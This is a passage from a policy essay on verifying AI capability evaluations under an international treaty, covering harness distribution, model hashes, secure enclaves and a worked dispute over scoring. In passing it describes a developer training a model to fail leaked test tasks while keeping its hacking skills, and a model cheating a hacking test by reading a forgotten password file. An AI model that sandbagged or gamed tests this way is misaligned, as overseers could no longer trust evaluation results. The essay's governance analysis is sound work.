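Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, which harms count and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An institute can have both, only one, or neither.

| | Controls what the test runs on | Does not control it |
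|---|---|---|
| Decides what to test | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Does not decide | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

They then recorded each member's part in each exercise. This gave 29 records, one short of a full set, because the United States did not take part in July 2025. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In July, four institutes that had no leading role added new material, such as tasks, measures or variations of the test. Australia, France and Korea also ran models, but the reports don't mention Kenya running a model in any exercise.

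Kenya's role grew from grading and analysing the Kiswahili answers in February to writing tasks, translating, grading and helping to analyse the hacking runs in July. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own rules. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya found that they disagreed with its graders on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best able to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, though they don't claim that this caused the errors.

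Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in July as extractive collaboration, which seems harsh given that its institute wrote ten of the tasks. Canada's records, like Kenya's, include translation, grading and analysis but no model runs, so national wealth can't fully explain why some institutes didn't run models.

The coding relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work in more detail than anyone else's. "None recorded" therefore doesn't mean that an institute did nothing, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred the tasks they had. Seven of the 29 records are essentially blank because the pilot's report names only its leaders. Sources can also conflict, as when Adan and colleagues count Japan as a co-leader of the language test but Vij and colleagues write in their summary that Singapore led it. Three researchers coded every case separately and settled their differences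 by discussion, but they don't report how often they disagreed.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, including Kenya's part in the two later exercises. No project that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

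They recommend that each participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models, lead at least one part, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tasks it helped to write. Kenya may already have much of what it needs to rerun the February test, because the prompts are public and anyone can download both models. It would still need computers, and people who can run the harness and recognise a faulty result.

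Another of the twelve projects suggests that computers may be the easier requirement to meet. A team in Barcelona tested software for reading fetal ultrasound scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. The software needed only one ordinary graphics card, but the hospitals supplied the images and did none of the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and authority rather than hardware.

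## Would sending harnesses to treaty parties make AI test results checkable?

The institutes in the joint exercises could work with one test because none of them distrusted the others, but a treaty has to work between governments that do distrust each other. An international inspectorate might test a company's new model and report that it is too good at breaking into computers, and the company's home government might reject the finding. One possible remedy, based on the CTBTO's practice, is to send every party the evaluation harness, as the IDC sends out NDC-in-a-Box, so that each can check the result.

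That would work only if five things were true.

1. Every party can receive the identical test.
2. Every party can apply it to the same model, or obtain the full logs of the original run.
3. Results are stable enough for a difference between two scores to mean something.
4. Distributing the test does not spoil it.
5. The parties have the staff, the computing power and the freedom to run the test and publish what they find.

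Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Papers that use the test ban as a model for AI treaties mostly propose monitoring computers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of the test-ban sensor network, but draws lessons for tracking the specialised chips on which companies train models. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties and proposes an inspectorate with a monitoring network partly inspired by the CTBTO's. The inspectorate would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes joint trials of AI monitoring, modelled on the work of the Group of Scientific Experts but in much shorter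 cycles. That group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the test ban later adopted.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty that would limit training, gives a reason for this preference, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, adds that models are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. If they are right, a government could check a test result perfectly and still know little about the danger. Sending out harnesses can at best show whether an inspectorate did its work properly.

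Published work covers three of the five conditions: the identity of the model, the secrecy of the test, and the testers' resources and independence. The other two, an identical test and stable results, are inferred from CTBTO practice and the statistics of AI tests, as is the claim that meeting all five would let a state check an international body.

### An identical test for everyone

Sending harnesses to treaty parties is the easiest condition to meet, because software costs almost nothing to copy, the inspectorate can sign it digitally, and frameworks such as Inspect are already free.

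The difficulty is that some tests depend on outside resources. If a task asks the model to search the web, the pages may have changed by the time a second government runs it. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention that Anthropic dealt with this in one evaluation by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Some public tests also use a language model to imitate the tools, so the same command can produce a different reply each time. Seah and colleagues avoided this by writing the tools by hand.

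If the harness relies on a hosted grader model, nobody can repeat the scoring if the model's owner changes or retires it. The inspectorate could instead use an open-weight grader and send its weights with the harness, though that grader might perform less well than the best commercial model.

### The same model for everyone

The IDC can send the Wonju waveform to 188 states without losing anything. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are riskier to share because they may have cost tens of millions of dollars or more to create, and whoever holds them can run the model without the company's safeguards. If the inspectorate suspects that a model is dangerous, sending its weights to every treaty party would spread the danger.

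The company and its home government also control access to the model. North Korea can't switch off seismometers in other countries, but a government that expects an unfavourable result can try to stop outsiders from testing the model.

Most outside evaluators therefore use hosted access, sending questions over the internet to the company's computers and getting the answers back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that a company might change the model between a test and its release to customers, because a cautious version may do better in a safety test and a less cautious one may sell better. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would have little need for such software, since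 it usually knows who is testing its model and when.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that testers could tell whether two runs used the same version without learning how it works. This would prevent accidental confusion, but a dishonest company could give two versions the same identifier.

A hash is harder to fake. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single weight in a model would change its hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that calculates the hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks inside a protected part of a computer, then signs a statement linking these hashes to the score. A customer who later uses the model can check that it is the one with that score. MIRI also mentions methods that could catch a company trying to substitute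 a weaker model in a test.

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, which they had to compress to fit into the protected memory. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and the system was about 110 times slower. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the uncompressed one 58.9%. Part of that gap came from the compression, so a signed statement about a compressed model is weak evidence about the full one. Newer graphics chips have their own protected memory, which should remove much of the cost.

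Matching hashes show only that two parties tested the same file. The company may have another version that is better at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues note that testers who want to know the most a model can do need a version without safeguards, which companies are especially reluctant to share.

Companies retire old models, so a model may no longer be available if a dispute begins a year after its test. A treaty could require companies to keep an encrypted copy of every tested model for several years, much longer than the seven days for which seismic stations must keep their recordings.

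The condition allows logs as an alternative, and logs can be sent almost as easily as waveforms. But they contain the tasks, and perhaps a working attack program that the model wrote. Rival companies could also use the recorded answers to train their own models. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival may infer from stored data with future analytical tools.

### What a different score proves

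Two parties that test the same model honestly can get scores several points apart by chance, so a treaty would have to specify how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Testers can reduce this variation by using the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. If a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 70%, the tester can record 0.7 without asking the question a hundred times. This doesn't help much with an agent that takes 30 steps to break into a program, because there are too many possible sequences of steps. Bucknall and colleagues note that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out undisclosed details of the model, so companies have a reason to hide them.

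Changing the harness can affect a model's score far more than chance does, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A government that wants to clear its own company's model could choose a harness that leaves out useful memory features, run the test honestly and report a low score.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If one party gets the model to break into a program, and the log shows that it didn't cheat, the model has the ability. If another party fails, the model may lack the ability, or the party may have used a poor prompt. A rerun can therefore show that an inspectorate underestimated a model, but it is poor evidence that the inspectorate overestimated one. To overturn a finding of danger, a government needs the original logs so that it can show what was wrong with the successful attempts.

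### Keeping a test useful after many states have it

Any number of governments can analyse a seismic recording without making it less useful, but an AI test can lose its value if its tasks get into a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined, and another in which larger models gained more from leaked tasks. According to a transparency index cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, no major developer adequately reports how much its training data overlap with the tests.

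Sending the test tasks to more parties makes a leak more likely. Suppose each party has a 1% chance a year of leaking them through a hacker or a careless contractor, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is then about 10% with ten parties and about 85% with 188.

The effect of a leak depends on what the test measures. If a developer accidentally trained a model on leaked hacking tasks, the model would score higher and look more dangerous than it is, which the developer would want to avoid. A dishonest developer could use the same leak to train the model to fail only those tasks and keep its other hacking skills. If the test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, even accidental training on leaked prompts can make the model look safer.

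Some tests are also dangerous to share, like the questions about biological weapons that developers already withhold. A hacking harness sets problems and scores the attempts automatically, and a state could use those scored attempts to train a better hacking model.

One remedy is to distribute only some of the tasks, as benchmark makers already do. Bucknall and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI test, because sending the fully private part to a company's computers might have leaked it.

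An inspectorate could split its tasks at random, give one half to all parties and keep the other half secret. A model that solved 60 of 100 distributed tasks but only 30 of 100 secret ones would probably have seen the distributed ones before. The inspectorate could publish a hash of the secret half before the test and release the tasks some years later, when it no longer needed them, so that the parties could check that nobody had changed them. Until then, they would have to trust the inspectorate for half of the result.

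Another remedy is a sealed test environment, which runs an evaluator's tasks on a company's model without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the tasks to the company. Trask and colleagues tried this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software that it has loaded and signs it with the key.
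3. The company and the evaluator compare the hash with that of the software they have agreed on.
4. If it matches, the company sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks.
5. The test runs once both sides have approved the code, and the enclave releases the results to whichever side they have chosen.

Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. The prompts came from a reserve set within a safety test by the consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Staff of AVERI, an institute for independent AI evaluation, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's institute ran a similar test with its own secret prompts. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's blog, say the method adds less than 5% to the computing needed.

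The pilot is good evidence that the method can work between partners who cooperate, but it would not satisfy a government that suspected Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's own parts with open software would have been too much work. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild the exact version that ran. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's statement about its software. Google employs many of the people who wrote the paper, which discloses these weaknesses but doesn't include the model's scores.

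MIRI doubts that existing AI chips are secure against a well-resourced state. The main manufacturers of enclave hardware, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are also American, so China would have to trust companies under its rival's jurisdiction. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust, but the secrets would then be only as safe as the weakest of these chips.

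Outsiders can't find faults in secret tasks. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping secret only what has to be. Daley proposes a panel that has security clearances or that both sides trust, which would protect the methods but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. Such a panel could find a bad task, but for the most dangerous tests, governments would again have to trust a small group of experts, which sending out harnesses was meant to avoid.

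### Staff, computers and permission to publish

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. A seismologist at a national data centre has few potential private employers, but someone who can find a flaw in a hacking test could probably earn several times an inspector's pay at a company whose model the test covers. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate would have to keep retraining the people who stayed.

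Computing power is a smaller obstacle for a single test. If all 188 parties reran a $26,000 evaluation, like one run of GPT-6 Astra, they would spend about $4.9 million, or 3.5% of the CTBTO's 2025 budget. If each party ran it ten times, the total would be about a third of that budget for one test of one model. The parties would therefore have to share the work or rerun only the results they doubted.

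Funding for the reruns also has to come from someone who can't withdraw it. Adan and colleagues give an evaluator full credit for resources it controls throughout a funded project, but only partial credit for a company's free computing allowance, because the company can withdraw it. They also count whether the evaluator can choose which models to test and publish without approval. A treaty could set up a common budget for the reruns and give each party the right to publish its score and reasons, but not the secret tasks.

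As in the test-ban system, a few capable states with opposing interests could protect the others by checking the results. But the states with the best evaluators are likely to be the ones whose companies the inspectorate tests. Each has good reason to look for mistakes in its rival's favourable results, so other governments would have to decide whether an objection was sound or merely served the state that raised it.

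### Four ways to organise the checks

An inspectorate that sent treaty parties its signed logs and the scorer would come closest to what the CTBTO does. A party could rerun the scoring and read every attempt at very little cost, without access to the model. The main risk is that the inspectorate could run a test three times and send out the logs of the run it liked best. To prevent that, it could register each run publicly before starting it.

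With hosted access, each party would run the harness on the model through the company's computers. The party could change the prompt, give the model more attempts or look for broken tools. However, the company could record the tasks. Some developers promise not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues see no clear way for an evaluator to verify this. The company could also block a user whose results it disliked.

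A secured facility would hold encrypted copies of the weights and let the parties bring their own harnesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes a similar data centre that states would verify together and that would process private data without revealing it. Enclaves alone may not be secure enough for this. But Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for immature technology. For a test facility, that could mean guards from rival states and no internet connection. Size might also be a problem, because the pilot with Gemini used one chip and the largest models need many machines.

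In a joint run, observers from several states would watch the inspectorate prepare, run and score the test. An observer could object to a wrong setting before it affected the result. The nearest precedent is the July 2025 exercise, in which other institutes graded Singapore's runs. Poorer states would need only a trained observer and the money to send them. But an observer can't notice everything during a long run, and may not be able to object after the run ends.

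| Design | What a state can rerun | What it can reanalyse | What it can dispute | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs with the scorer | The scoring only | Every recorded attempt | Grades, rules and arithmetic | That the logs are complete and come from the right model |
| Harness with hosted access | The whole test, on the model now on offer | Its own new attempts | The harness, and scores that seem too low | The company |
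| Harness with weights in a secured facility | The whole test, on the same weights | Whatever the facility releases | The harness, the settings and the score | The facility and its hardware |
| Joint run with observers | Nothing, unless the states repeat the run | The logs, if observers receive them | The procedure, as it happens | Its own observers' skill |

The designs work best together. Logs are easy enough to send out after every test, and the parties could reserve the facility for cases in which the logs leave serious doubt. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states rarely demand formal inspections of a country with a powerful protector, and they want unusual data to trigger inspections automatically. Similarly, if a party rejected more than, say, 5% of the recorded attempts, an AI treaty could require the inspectorate to repeat those tasks in front of observers.

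### A dispute over 18 attempts

Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 25% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. The inspectorate tests a company's new model, counts 62 successes and reports a score of 31%. The company's home government receives the signed logs and the scorer.

It first reruns the scorer and also gets 62, so the arithmetic is right. Its analysts then read the 62 successful attempts. In 18 of them, the model found the password in an ordinary file, where the people who built the test had left it, and didn't break into the program. The government counts these attempts as cheating, which leaves 44 successes, or 22%, and announces that the model is below the limit.

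Both scores come from the same 200 attempts. As in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on how the analysts treat cheating. Here it depends on how many of the 18 objections other governments accept, and on whether a rejected attempt counts as a failure or is left out of the total.

| Attempts rejected | Rejected attempts count as failures | Rejected attempts drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 of 200 (31.0%) | 62 of 200 (31.0%) |
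| 12 | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 50 of 188 (26.6%) |
| 13 | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 49 of 187 (26.2%) |
| 17 | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 45 of 183 (24.6%) |
| 18 | 44 of 200 (22.0%) | 44 of 182 (24.2%) |

The model falls below the limit once other governments accept 13 of the objections if rejected attempts count as failures, or 17 if those attempts are excluded from the total.

The government also had no reason to read the 138 failures. Suppose a rival state reads them and finds that a broken tool stopped the model in ten. Excluding both the 18 and these ten gives a score of 44 out of 172, or 25.6%, which puts the model over the limit again. A fair review has to cover the failures as carefully as the successes, preferably with graders who don't know which result would help their government.

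Only the logs make this dispute possible. With hosted access, the home government could have rerun the test and found the forgotten file, but it wouldn't have known how many of the original 62 successes depended on that file. If a secured facility had released only a total, as the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues does, nobody outside could have questioned any individual attempt. Observers at a joint run might have noticed the model opening the file, but they would have needed the logs to count the cases.

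The logs can't show whether the model would have solved the 18 tasks without the file. To find out, someone has to remove the file and rerun those tasks on the same model, in the secured facility or in front of observers. If the model solves seven or more of them, it has at least 51 successes and is over the limit. If it solves six, it is exactly at 25%. The inspectorate and the government could agree on this procedure even if they never agreed on what cheating means.

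They might well disagree about that. The inspectorate could reply that finding a forgotten password is part of the skill, because real intruders look for them. The government could answer that the treaty limits the ability to break into programs. The wording of the treaty might settle this, but more data would not. Chance also leaves some doubt about both figures. A model that would solve exactly 25% of such tasks in the long run would score 62 or more about 3% of the time, and 44 or fewer nearly 20% of the time. So the inspectorate's figure is fairly good evidence that the model is over the limit, while the government's lower figure is weak evidence that it is under.

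The limit is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Choosing a limit of 25% over 20% or 30% would be the same kind of decision, and a government that disliked a result could always say the limit had been wrong.

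The parties could still prevent many disputes by agreeing, before the first test, on a short list of acceptable scoring rules and having the inspectorate publish the score under each. The method of Qin and Tong then separates the claims that hold under every rule from those that don't. In this case, the claim that the model solves more than 20% of the tasks holds whether the 18 attempts are counted as successes, counted as failures or excluded, but the claim that it solves more than 25% does not hold under all three rules. The governments would have to decide in advance what happens if the rules give different results. Requiring safeguards only if every rule puts the model over the limit would favour the company, while requiring them if any rule does would favour caution.
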